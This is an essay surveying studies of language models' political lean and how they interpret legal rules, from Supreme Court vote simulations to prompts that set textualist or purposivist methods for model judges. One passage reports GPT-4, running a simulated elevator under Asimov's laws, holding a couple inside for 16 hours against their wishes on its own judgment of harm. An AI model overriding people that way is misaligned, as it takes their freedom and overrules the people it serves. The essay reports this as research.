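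The scale also puts Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett closer to the center than Kennedy, though most observers would put Gorsuch well to Kennedy's right. Scalia died before any of the three joined the Court, so the scale can compare them with him only indirectly, through colleagues who served with both and through the models. The models also supply most of the data. Forty models answering 1,749 questions could give up to about 70,000 answers, while nine Justices voting in the 1,444 cases with recorded votes give about 13,000. The line that best explains the grid may therefore partly reflect nonpolitical differences among the models, such as a habit of choosing the first option. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, was the only one whose answers often changed when the researchers reordered the options, and it was among the most "liberal".

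The task was also far from what a judge does. The models saw a description of the case instead of the briefs and the record, and were asked to pick a side without working through the argument. The chart leaves out eight of the 40 models, which answered "neither" in more than half the cases.

The models may also have remembered the real decisions, since newspapers and law reviews have discussed many of these cases at length. Remembering them can't explain why the models are further left, though it may have moved some of them to the right. Roberts and Kennedy were usually in the majority, so a model that repeated the Court's decisions would be close to them, and none was.

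Researchers can rule out a model's memory of case outcomes by testing it on cases decided after it was trained. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every argued case from the term that began in October 2025, after all four models were released. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual performance measures made them look better than they were. The study tested only predictions of the Court's decisions, and a model can predict a conservative ruling without favoring it.

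### The same model in three roles

Aldahoul and colleagues stress that they measured the positions a model expresses in an assigned role, and that a model doesn't have a single underlying ideology, as a legislator might. Their results support this. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted as a member of Congress, near the center as a Justice, and among the most liberal when it answered survey questions as a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal models in Congress and among the most conservative as a voter.

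The models leaned most clearly on 46 questions from a large national voter survey, which covered subjects such as abortion, guns and health care. Every model came out on the Democratic side. The most liberal models were further left than the average strong Democrat, and the most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The models' average variance on these questions was 0.60, which corresponds to about four in five answers on the same side, whereas in the Court cases their answers split almost evenly.

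The same models lean much more when asked what they support than when asked who should win a case. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest this is because the political direction of a case is rarely obvious from its text. A description of a dispute over pension deadlines gives a liberal model little to react to, but a question about banning assault rifles gives it a lot. The even split could also mean that the models were following the law, or guessing. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it has no independent measure of what the law required.

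The study also tested whether the wording of the survey prompt explained the lean. After a verb was changed or the instruction to pretend was dropped, the models' answers still agreed with the originals at about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The study calls the positions "essentially invariant" to the verb, which is too strong. If a model's answers were split evenly between support and oppose, a kappa of 0.7 would mean that about one answer in seven had changed. Still, the models stayed on the same side overall. The test covered only the survey questions, not the Court cases.

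### Survey answers before and after instruction tuning

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In instruction tuning, developers train it to respond helpfully to requests, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its answers. To find out at which stage the political lean appears, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They ran each version ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first, and kept the most common answer to each question.

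The scale runs from about −3 for the average strong Democrat to about +4 for the average strong Republican. The table shows how many points each model moved left after tuning.

| Model family | Leftward shift, 2022 survey | Leftward shift, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base models were mostly near the center, but Llama was already between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions. After tuning, all three were close to strong Democrats. Qwen's shift on the 2022 questions was almost half the distance between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning creates the lean or substantially increases it.

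It is less clear that the base models were politically moderate. A base model isn't trained to answer questions, and one that answered many of them arbitrarily would also end up near the center. Their answers were a near-even mix of liberal and conservative positions, which fits this explanation. The answers weren't random, since reversing the order of the options changed fewer than 15% of the models' usual answers. But a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, chose the first option on every question, so the researchers excluded it. Tuning may have created the lean, or it may have revealed a lean from pretraining by making the models answer coherently. Three families are also a small sample, and the researchers didn't compare base and tuned models on the Court cases.

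### GPT-4o and the war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used to test federal judges and law students. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy for the defendant did not, so it behaved like the students rather than the judges. According to Tech.co's news report *Study*, GPT followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. Those figures are loosely reported, but they suggest that GPT-4o and the students followed precedent at fairly similar rates.

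Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge (*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the facts that made the defendant sympathetic, but always treated them as legally irrelevant.

In their summary, which the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, they infer that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Failed prompts on one model and one case can't establish that. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, and compared them with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored considerations of justice when told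 to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. People given either instruction tended to balance the two. If a model's architecture made it formalist, it would not disregard the rules so readily when told to decide by justice.

Katz and Zamir also found that asking models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalist, though still much more rigid than people. Posner and Saran found no such shift. The two studies used different cases, and Katz and Zamir may have had enough decisions to detect a small effect. The results also seem to differ on precedent, which had little effect on the models' answers in Katz and Zamir's experiments. Their models may already have been applying the stated rule, so precedents added nothing, whereas in the war-crimes appeal the precedent was one of the main legal arguments.

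GPT-4o's behavior was not necessarily good judging. Posner and Saran reason that if experienced judges are better at their job than law students, a model that decides like a student is missing something. But the judges' response to legally irrelevant facts about the defendant may not have been a skill. A better reason to doubt GPT-4o's judging is that the precedent was weak, and an experienced judge might rightly have discounted it.

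In his lecture, reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner also suggested that models are formalist because they learn the "official story" of law, the reasoning in published opinions, and not the motives and pressures behind real decisions. The judges' written reasons in the war-crimes experiment fit this, since none mentioned the defendant's character. A model trained on millions of such opinions would learn that courts discuss precedent and not whether they liked the defendant. Posner also warned that when a model gives legal reasons for a decision, "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations". The experiment avoids that problem because the researchers varied the defendant at random and compared the model's decisions, not its stated reasons.

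### Rules, standards and newer models

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a language model to repeat the car-accident experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. The model had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a lawsuit over a crash. It played a judge in either Wyoming, which uses the place-of-accident rule, or South Dakota, which uses a more open standard.

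GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some of the other models departed from it, as the judges had. Klerman and Spamann found that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide based on where the accident happened anyway, and that judges were somewhat biased toward plaintiffs under both approaches.

The perfect scores depend on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting a departure from the law as an error, but point out that a judge who departs under a standard may be using the discretion that the standard gives her. An experiment like this needs a right answer, so its designers have to choose facts that point to one state. It is therefore a good way to check whether a model can apply a legal test without distraction or mistakes, but it shows little about what a model does when the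 facts point both ways. A car crash between private parties also has little political content, so even a strongly partisan model would have no particular reason to prefer Kansas law to Nebraska law.

The experiments therefore show that these models can apply a settled rule reliably, and that one kind of irrelevant fact did not sway GPT-4o. They don't show whether GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro would be neutral between a union and an employer when a statute can be read either way.

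### Clear rules and open texts

A small political lean can decide every open case without affecting the clear ones. In one dispute under the invented law on protective clothing, a worker wants pay for taking off her apron, and the words "putting on" count heavily against her. In another, she wants pay for putting on a face mask, and "protective clothing" could reasonably include masks or not. Suppose a slight lean toward workers raises the odds that the model rules for the worker by about two-thirds in both disputes.

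| Dispute | Chance of a ruling for the worker, no lean | Chance with the lean | Ruling if the model always gives its likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking off an apron | 2% | 3% | Employer, every time |
| Putting on a face mask | 50% | 62% | Worker, every time |

A researcher who tested only the first dispute would conclude that the model was a strict textualist, while one who tested only the second would conclude that it always ruled for workers. The last column matters because researchers often set models to give their most likely answer, as Aldahoul and colleagues did, and then report that the answers are very consistent. A model can be consistent in this way and still have a lean, for example if it rules for the worker in every doubtful case.

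*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law article, offers a useful account of why models might behave like this. It compares a pretrained model to a judge bound by precedent, because both draw on the structure of past decisions to deal with a new situation, and that structure limits what they can produce. When several answers fit the past equally well, something else has to select one. Attitudinalists would say that judges then choose according to their politics. The survey comparison suggests that instruction tuning is part of what selects a model's answer, since the three tested models moved left at that stage.

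The best evidence that models diverge on open legal questions comes from contract law. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. The law generally allows this if the party breaking the contract pays, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether it is right. Although the facts were economically identical, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3%, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%, according to Vanderbilt Law School's summary of the study.

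GPT-5 made no errors in the car-accident case, but that record doesn't indicate that it would always favor breaking a profitable contract, or that another model would almost never do so. The study shows that careful models can give opposite answers where the law permits either, each with near certainty. It doesn't measure political lean, because the disagreement isn't between left and right and the models were giving advice instead of deciding a case.

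Rizner and Krzus also found that adding a clause fixing in advance the sum payable for a breach made models recommend breach more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average, as if the clause had put a price on breaking the promise. Telling a model to act as an attorney made some model families more likely to recommend breach and others less likely. A neutral-sounding professional instruction can therefore push two models in opposite directions. This is another reason to be careful with the Supreme Court results, because every model there was told to act as a judge.

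Users may also find it hard to notice when a model has made a choice of this kind. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the well-known question of whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Some scholars think models could help with such questions by approximating how most people would read the words, which would give judges less room to pick a convenient dictionary. The article objects that a model adopts one view of what the term should cover and presents it as a fact about language, which it calls "normative smuggling". The judge then doesn't see the rival readings that the dispute is about. This is an argument, not an experimental finding. A judge with a dictionary can do the same thing, but has to publish reasons that the losing party can attack on appeal.

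The lean also appears in ordinary political conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 real political questions that people had asked older versions of ChatGPT and gave them to five newer models from other companies. Three other models labeled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral. Most answers were neutral, but all five tested models gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, by margins from 7 percentage points (Grok 4.1 Fast) to 23.5 (Mistral Large 3). Criminal justice, where courts often have to interpret vague statutes, was one of the subjects on which the tested models most consistently gave liberal answers. However, the labeling models agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.38), and a liberal answer about prison reform doesn't show how a model would read a sentencing law.

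A direct test would give models a politically charged statute, worded clearly in one version and vaguely in another, and swap the politics of the parties. Kahan and colleagues' problem about the family-counseling center already includes such a swap. If GPT-5 treated the pro-choice and anti-abortion centers alike when the statute was clear but differently when it was vague, that would be good evidence that its political lean affects its decisions only where the text leaves room. The study of Supreme Court votes did not measure how clear the law was, and Posner and Saran's experiments did not vary anything political, so neither can provide that evidence.

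## Telling a language model which interpretive method to use

A developer can write an interpretive method into a language model's prompt and keep it there for every dispute, whereas a judge can drop her method whenever she likes. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found that such an instruction made five models agree with each other somewhat more often, and that textualist and purposivist instructions worked about equally well. They didn't record which side the answers favored. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2024) tested two political disputes, and changing the method reversed the result in both. Two cases are too few to show whether a method restrains a model's politics or just replaces them with the politics of whoever wrote the prompt.

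### Models that judge by written rules

Language models already apply politically charged rules. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, the district asked ChatGPT to screen the whole catalogue instead of having people review each book. For many novels, the result depends on whether mentioning a sex act in passing counts as depicting it, so a textualist and a purposivist could remove different books.

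Developers also use models as judges while they train other models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the developer writes a list of principles. A model criticizes and revises draft answers using randomly chosen principles, and the developer trains a new model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer trains on those choices too. If the judging model takes "harm" to include hurt feelings, the finished model will learn to avoid hurting feelings, without the appellate review that a judge's interpretation can receive.

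He and colleagues show how broadly a model can read a word like "harm." They gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They told GPT-4 that it ran an elevator in a city under lockdown during a deadly epidemic, and that a couple insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors with the couple inside and was still holding them after 16 hours, when one of them was in tears. It counted the risk of infection outside as harm and decided on its own that this outweighed the harm of confinement.

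### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They drew 5,000 conversations from a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. Five open models (Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B) acted as judges. Each read a rule, a user's request and the chatbot's response, and answered yes or no on whether the response complied with the rule.

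Without any instruction on method, the models often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The models split in 94% of conversations over the rule that a response must clearly recognize a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and in 86% over the rule that it must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but in only 24% over the rule against torture and slavery.

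He and colleagues then wrote twelve interpretive instructions. The Narrow instruction, which corresponds to textualism, tells the model to apply the ordinary meaning of the words, as an objectively reasonable user of words would, and not to guess at any broader purpose. The Broad instruction, which corresponds to purposivism, tells the model to serve the rule's purpose even if that means departing from the literal text. The other ten adapt canons from Scalia and Garner's *Reading Law*, such as the canon that a list implicitly excludes anything it doesn't mention.

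The Broad instruction goes further than most purposivists would. The canon that He and colleagues cite as its source favors a rule's purpose only among readings the text permits. The rules also came with no committee reports or drafts, so a model following Broad had to guess what Anthropic wanted. Katz's participants likewise had to guess the legislature's intent when he told them to follow it.

Without an instruction on how to interpret rules, the models usually read them broadly. He and colleagues looked at conversations where the Narrow and Broad instructions led a model to opposite answers, and checked which answer the model gave without an instruction. All five models leaned toward Broad on average, though by different amounts. Broad readings dominated entirely for the rules on minimizing existential risks and on encouraging life, liberty and personal security. For two rules, one against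 toxicity and racism and one against offending non-Western cultures, most models leaned toward Narrow.

The general pattern probably has a practical reason. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe and a rule requires the response to encourage liberty. Read literally, the rule forbids any recipe. A model that considers the rule's purpose will allow the recipe because it doesn't harm liberty. But He and colleagues point out that a model given no interpretive instruction is therefore not neutral between methods.

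### What entropy measures

He and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of answers is. If a share p of the judges answer yes, the entropy in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With five judges, the entropy is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split 4 to 1, and 0.97 when they split 3 to 2. For each rule, He and colleagues averaged the entropy over all the conversations. The average for the equality rule was 0.81, which implies that the models split 3 to 2 in about half of the conversations.

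The entropy measure does not depend on which side wins. Suppose five models decide whether "protective clothing" includes a face mask, and three rule for the worker and two for the employer. The entropy is 0.97. A developer adds an instruction, all five now rule for the worker, and the entropy falls to 0. By this measure the instruction is a complete success, even if the models agree because they share a lean toward workers. Most tested models share a liberal lean on political questions, so agreement among them is poor evidence of neutrality.

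The agreement among the five model judges is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two are Qwen models and two are Gemma models, and models from one company are likely to have similar training data and tendencies.

### How much the instructions helped

He and colleagues tested the twelve instructions only on the five rules that had divided the models most. The table gives the average entropy for the instructions most relevant here. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.02 or 0.03, and the last column is a simple average of the other five.

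| Instruction | Make few assumptions about the user | Recognize equality | Show caution | Seek only humanity's benefit | Be flexible and prefer human control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Narrow (textualist) | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Broad (purposivist) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| A list excludes what it omits | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
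| Every word adds meaning | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Each of the twelve instructions reduced average disagreement, to between 0.52 and 0.61. Narrow and Broad each reduced it by about an eighth. Narrow produced more agreement on the rules about humanity's benefit and human control, and Broad produced more on the other three. Since the results by rule are mixed and the totals are almost the same, they give little support to either side of the human debate.

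Telling models to apply the canon that every word adds meaning worked best on average, cutting disagreement by nearly a quarter. Models may follow a single canon more uniformly than a whole theory of interpretation because it is more specific. But He and colleagues found no instruction that worked best for every rule.

Some of the improvement may come from a warning in the prompts rather than from the methods. The prompts that named a method also warned the models that many rules contain ambiguities the judge must resolve. The prompts without a method didn't include this warning, and He and colleagues didn't test the warning on its own.

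The results may also not extend to the other 51 rules. For the rule about humanity's benefit, most instructions reduced disagreement where the models had disagreed, but raised it by more, on average, where they had agreed. Total disagreement still fell because the models had disagreed in 86% of conversations. If an instruction removed 0.15 bits where models disagreed and added 0.30 where they agreed, total disagreement would fall by about 0.09 for that rule. It would rise by about 0.19 for the rule against torture, where the models already agreed in 76% of conversations. Telling models how to read a rule they already read alike could therefore make them less consistent.

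Qwen2.5's answers barely changed with the interpretive instructions on the equality rule, which divided the models most. He and colleagues gave it all twelve instructions and picked out the few whose answers conflicted most, but the entropy among those answers was only 0.03. For that rule, replacing Qwen2.5 with another model would often change the answer, while telling Qwen2.5 to use purposivism instead of textualism would almost never change it. Qwen2.5 was much more sensitive to method on rules about long-term and existential risks, where the comparable figures were 0.47 and 0.54.

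### Whether fewer permitted methods mean less disagreement

A developer who restricts the set of permitted methods can raise entropy, although He and colleagues claim that this cannot happen because there are fewer methods to choose from. Suppose the worker wins her claim for face-mask time under ten of the twelve instructions and the employer wins under the other two. The entropy is 0.65 bits. If the developer now permits only two instructions, one that favors the worker and one that favors the employer, the entropy rises to 1 bit, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no question.

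The claim holds on average if the developer picks the permitted methods at random. Of the 66 possible pairs of instructions, 20 have one from each side and an entropy of 1, and the other 46 have an entropy of 0, so the average is 0.30, well below 0.65. But developers and courts don't pick methods at random. He and colleagues found that Narrow and Broad often appeared together among the instructions that produced the most disagreement. An institution that permits only textualism and purposivism, roughly the position of American judges, may therefore have picked a particularly bad pair for consistency.

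Permitting a single method avoids this problem in theory. In He and colleagues' equations, a judgment depends on the conversation and the method but not on which model applies it, so one method would produce complete agreement. But when all five models were given the same instruction, the average entropy never fell below 0.52, which is far from complete agreement. He and colleagues acknowledge that models may not follow a method correctly, and they don't expect naming a method to remove every source of ambiguity.

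Another reason is that a method can settle what a word means without settling whether it applies to a particular case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* distinguishes words with several meanings from words with one meaning but unclear boundaries. "Harmful" may mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful, and an instruction to read it narrowly might limit it to physical harm. Two models following that instruction could still disagree about whether a risky diet is harmful. Human judges who apply textualism face many similar choices.

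### Rewriting the rule

He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules, as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. They trained a small model to propose new wording that would get the same answer from Qwen2.5 under all twelve instructions. For the five rules they worked on, average entropy, which here measures disagreement between the instructions, fell from 0.34 to 0.04. The table uses a different measure, which compares five models under one instruction.

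The new wording often did this by settling the disputed question. The original rule on torture required responses to discourage and oppose it, while the rewritten rule only forbade promoting or condoning it. A response about an unrelated topic, such as soup, arguably breaks the first rule but clearly complies with the second. Most of the seven people He and colleagues asked thought this revision largely preserved the original meaning, but it removed the duty to speak against torture.

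A simpler technique, in which a model proposed revisions and the researchers kept whichever caused the least disagreement, turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into one that required every response to include a song or rhyme promoting safe behavior. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the new rule no longer addresses those risks. A rule can therefore constrain its interpreters perfectly and still not do what its drafters wanted, which is the purposivist's old complaint about following the letter of a law.

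### Whether models can find the ordinary meaning

A textualist instruction is useful only if the model can work out how ordinary people would understand the words. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 138 invented insurance disputes drawn from real policies. About 30 people had judged each dispute in an earlier study. Purushothama and colleagues told 15 models, the most advanced of which was GPT-4, to consider only how ordinary speakers of English would understand the key term. They asked about each dispute in nine ways, such as whether the claim was covered, whether it was not covered, and whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was covered.

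If a model had found the ordinary meaning, it should reach the same conclusion however the researchers asked the question. This happened in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, and five of those were from GPT-4. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the simplest question. When Purushothama and colleagues changed "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered", the share of answers favoring coverage moved by about 45 percentage points for the two Llama 70B models.

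Some of the nine questions confuse people too, such as one asking whether they disagree that someone is not covered. A model that gets a double negative wrong may still interpret "landscaping" correctly. But when Purushothama and colleagues set aside the four wordings that caused most of the problems, the models were still unanimous across the other five in only a third of cases.

GPT-4 came closest to human opinion. With the simplest wording, its answers matched the majority of people in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering that the person was covered. The 83% is somewhat inflated because the researchers set the cutoff between yes and no after seeing the human answers.

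One of GPT-4's worst errors involved a sculptor who filled her bathtub with paint. The tub cracked and the paint damaged the walls. Her insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did, presumably because paint isn't water. The prompt may have caused part of the error, since it asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is one. If so, it focused the model on the wrong words, which a lawyer or a judge could do on purpose.

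These models are old. Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and colleagues later tested GPT-5 on similar disputes and found it relatively robust to changes in wording when it reasoned before answering, though its answers still didn't match people's well. If that result holds, newer models will apply a textualist instruction more consistently but won't necessarily find the meaning textualists look for.

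Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople in 78% of disputes taken from real cases, and concluded that models can follow the public's understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to use a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. But that error rate should be compared with that of the judge's alternative, and according to Martínez, a judge with a dictionary fails to match the public's understanding about as often.

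### Whether models can recognize and use a judge's method

Newer models can recognize interpretive methods such as textualism about as reliably as annotators with legal training. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, among them GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, with three such annotators. All of them answered 14 questions about each of 220 Supreme Court opinions, including whether the opinion followed the text or the purpose behind it. The annotators agreed most on five questions, including the one about text and purpose, matching in roughly 76% to 81% of comparisons. On those five, the models agreed with the annotators 75% to 79% of the time.

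Zheng and colleagues then tested whether a model could use this knowledge. They built a profile of each Justice by scoring his or her earlier opinions on the same 14 questions, and asked the models to predict how that Justice would answer the main question in a new case. They withheld the Justice's name. For each case they asked about one Justice in the majority and one in dissent, so a model that ignored the profile would be right exactly half the time.

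| Prediction | Correct without a profile | Correct with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Justices in the majority | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Justices in dissent | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| All | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Without a profile, the models gave the Court's actual answer about 91% of the time, probably because they remembered the cases. The profile changed many of their answers in the right direction, but the models were still wrong about most of the dissenters. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 71% of the time overall, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller version of GPT-5.6, was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

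One of the 14 questions asked whether the law should favor limited government and traditional values or an active government and progressive change. When Zheng and colleagues removed it from the profiles, the models' accuracy was still about 10 points above chance, compared with about 12 when they kept it. This small drop doesn't show that the models were reasoning from legal philosophy rather than politics, because other questions in the profile are nearly as political, such as whether the law may treat groups differently to correct disadvantage. Cross also found that the Justices' methods line up with their politics, so a model can still infer a good deal about how a Justice will vote from a profile that mentions only textualism.

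The experiment measures prediction, and a model that can predict a textualist's vote may not follow a textualist instruction when it decides a case itself. The experiment does suggest a risk that a model told to decide as a textualist will predict what well-known textualists would do, including the influence of their politics, instead of working through the text.

### Abortion and affirmative action under different methods

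Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide two constitutional disputes that the Supreme Court had recently decided, *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, on abortion, and *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, on affirmative action. When the prompt named no method, both models followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. They did the same when told to decide as liberal living constitutionalists, who think the Constitution's meaning develops over time. When told to apply originalism, both models overruled the precedents in both cases.

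This comes closest to an experiment that gives one model the same political dispute under different methods and records who wins. An optimist could read it as evidence of constraint, since models that otherwise reached liberal results gave them up when the method required it. But the results fit other explanations at least as well:

- Originalism may have shifted the models toward conservative results without restraining them. In both cases it favored the conservative side, so the test can't separate a constraint from a tilt.
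- The models may have associated the word "originalism" with the Justices who call themselves originalists. Those Justices had already voted to overrule both precedents, and the models had probably read about it.
- The other instruction named a political side as well as a method, because it told the models to be liberals in the tradition of Brennan and Marshall.

The result when the prompt named no method is ambiguous too. The models may have upheld the precedents because they leaned left or because lower courts must follow precedent, and both reasons led to the same answer in these cases.

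A better experiment would describe the method without naming it, as He and colleagues' Narrow instruction does, and would include disputes where the text favors the liberal side. It would also vary the parties' politics while keeping their claims the same. Suppose a model with no instruction rules for a union organizer in 70 of 100 unclear pay disputes, and for an anti-union campaigner with the same claims in 50, a 20-point gap due to politics. If a textualist instruction changes the figures to 60 and 40, the method has hurt workers but hasn't constrained the model, because the gap remains. If it changes them to 45 and 45, the method has constrained the model. None of these researchers ran such a test, although a developer could do it in an afternoon.

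Coan and Surden's broader conclusion, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment", is that a judge who uses a model faces much the same moral and political choices as before, but makes them at another stage, by choosing the model, the wording of the question and the method. In their simplest example, a judge who asks only one model picks a method without knowing it. They asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the Third Amendment, which forbids the government to quarter soldiers in a house in peacetime without the owner's consent, stops a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT said no, because a governor isn't a soldier. Claude said yes, because the amendment protects homes from government intrusion.

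The strongest support for Coan and Surden's view may be that both models consistently changed their first answers in the two cases when given standard counterarguments. A method hardly constrains anyone if the first objection is enough to change the result. But Coan and Surden published this in December 2024, and a newer model might change its answers less readily.

"Conservation" overstates the case if it means the amount of judgment never changes. A judge who picks a method for each case after seeing the result has as much freedom as ever. But a court could adopt one model, one prompt and one method for all its cases, and publish them before any dispute arose. The court would still make a political choice in picking the method, but only once, and without knowing who would benefit. Coan and Surden accept that models could do better than human judges, who have biases of their own, on some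 tasks.

### Whether a model could constrain a judge

Optimists rely on the same comparison. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Hoffman and Arbel argue that models can be useful in interpretation without being perfectly accurate, as long as they are harder to misuse than the alternatives. Judge Kevin Newsom, who asked models about "landscaping", thinks they can predict how ordinary people use words because their training data ranges from novels to gossip magazines. A judge who has to ask a model and report its answer may get one that contradicts her view.

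A judge can also reword her question until she gets the answer she wants, a practice Purushothama and colleagues warn of as "prompt shopping". This could be easy with the older models, where adding one "not" caused a 45-point swing. Coan and Surden's models reached whichever result the method implied, so she could also choose a method for its result, just as judges can cite selectively in their opinions.

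Others can check a model's answers. If a judge publishes her prompt, the losing party can run it on other models, with other wordings and under the opposite method, and show the appeals court how often the answer changes. No one can test Scalia's reading of a statute this way. Such checks would restrain a judge only if courts required her to publish the prompt and gave no weight to an answer that changed with the wording.

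### What companies tell their models

Anthropic has since moved away from the short principles that He and colleagues tested. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for Claude, in which it asks the model to read unclear passages in the way that makes the whole document most coherent, given the text and Anthropic's explanations and broader intentions. OpenAI likewise asks its models, in its equivalent document, the Model Spec, to consider the intent behind instructions as well as the literal words.

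Both are closer to purposivism than to textualism, and so to how He and colleagues' models already read rules. They also supply explanations, which the 56 short rules lacked. These explanations work like a committee report, except that Anthropic published them as part of the document, so even a textualist could rely on them. A model that can read Anthropic's reasons has less need to guess at the company's purpose, which should leave less room for the model's own values.

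But the company that writes the rules also chooses the method, trains the model that applies them and decides whether an answer was right. In a court, different people do most of these jobs. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes this as a shift in the power to settle meaning, from people who must justify their readings in public to model designers. If a model and its designers both lean left on an unclear question about, say, immigration, telling the model to follow the designers' intentions would preserve the lean. Telling it to follow the text might not remove the lean either, but a user who disagreed could at least point to the rule's wording.
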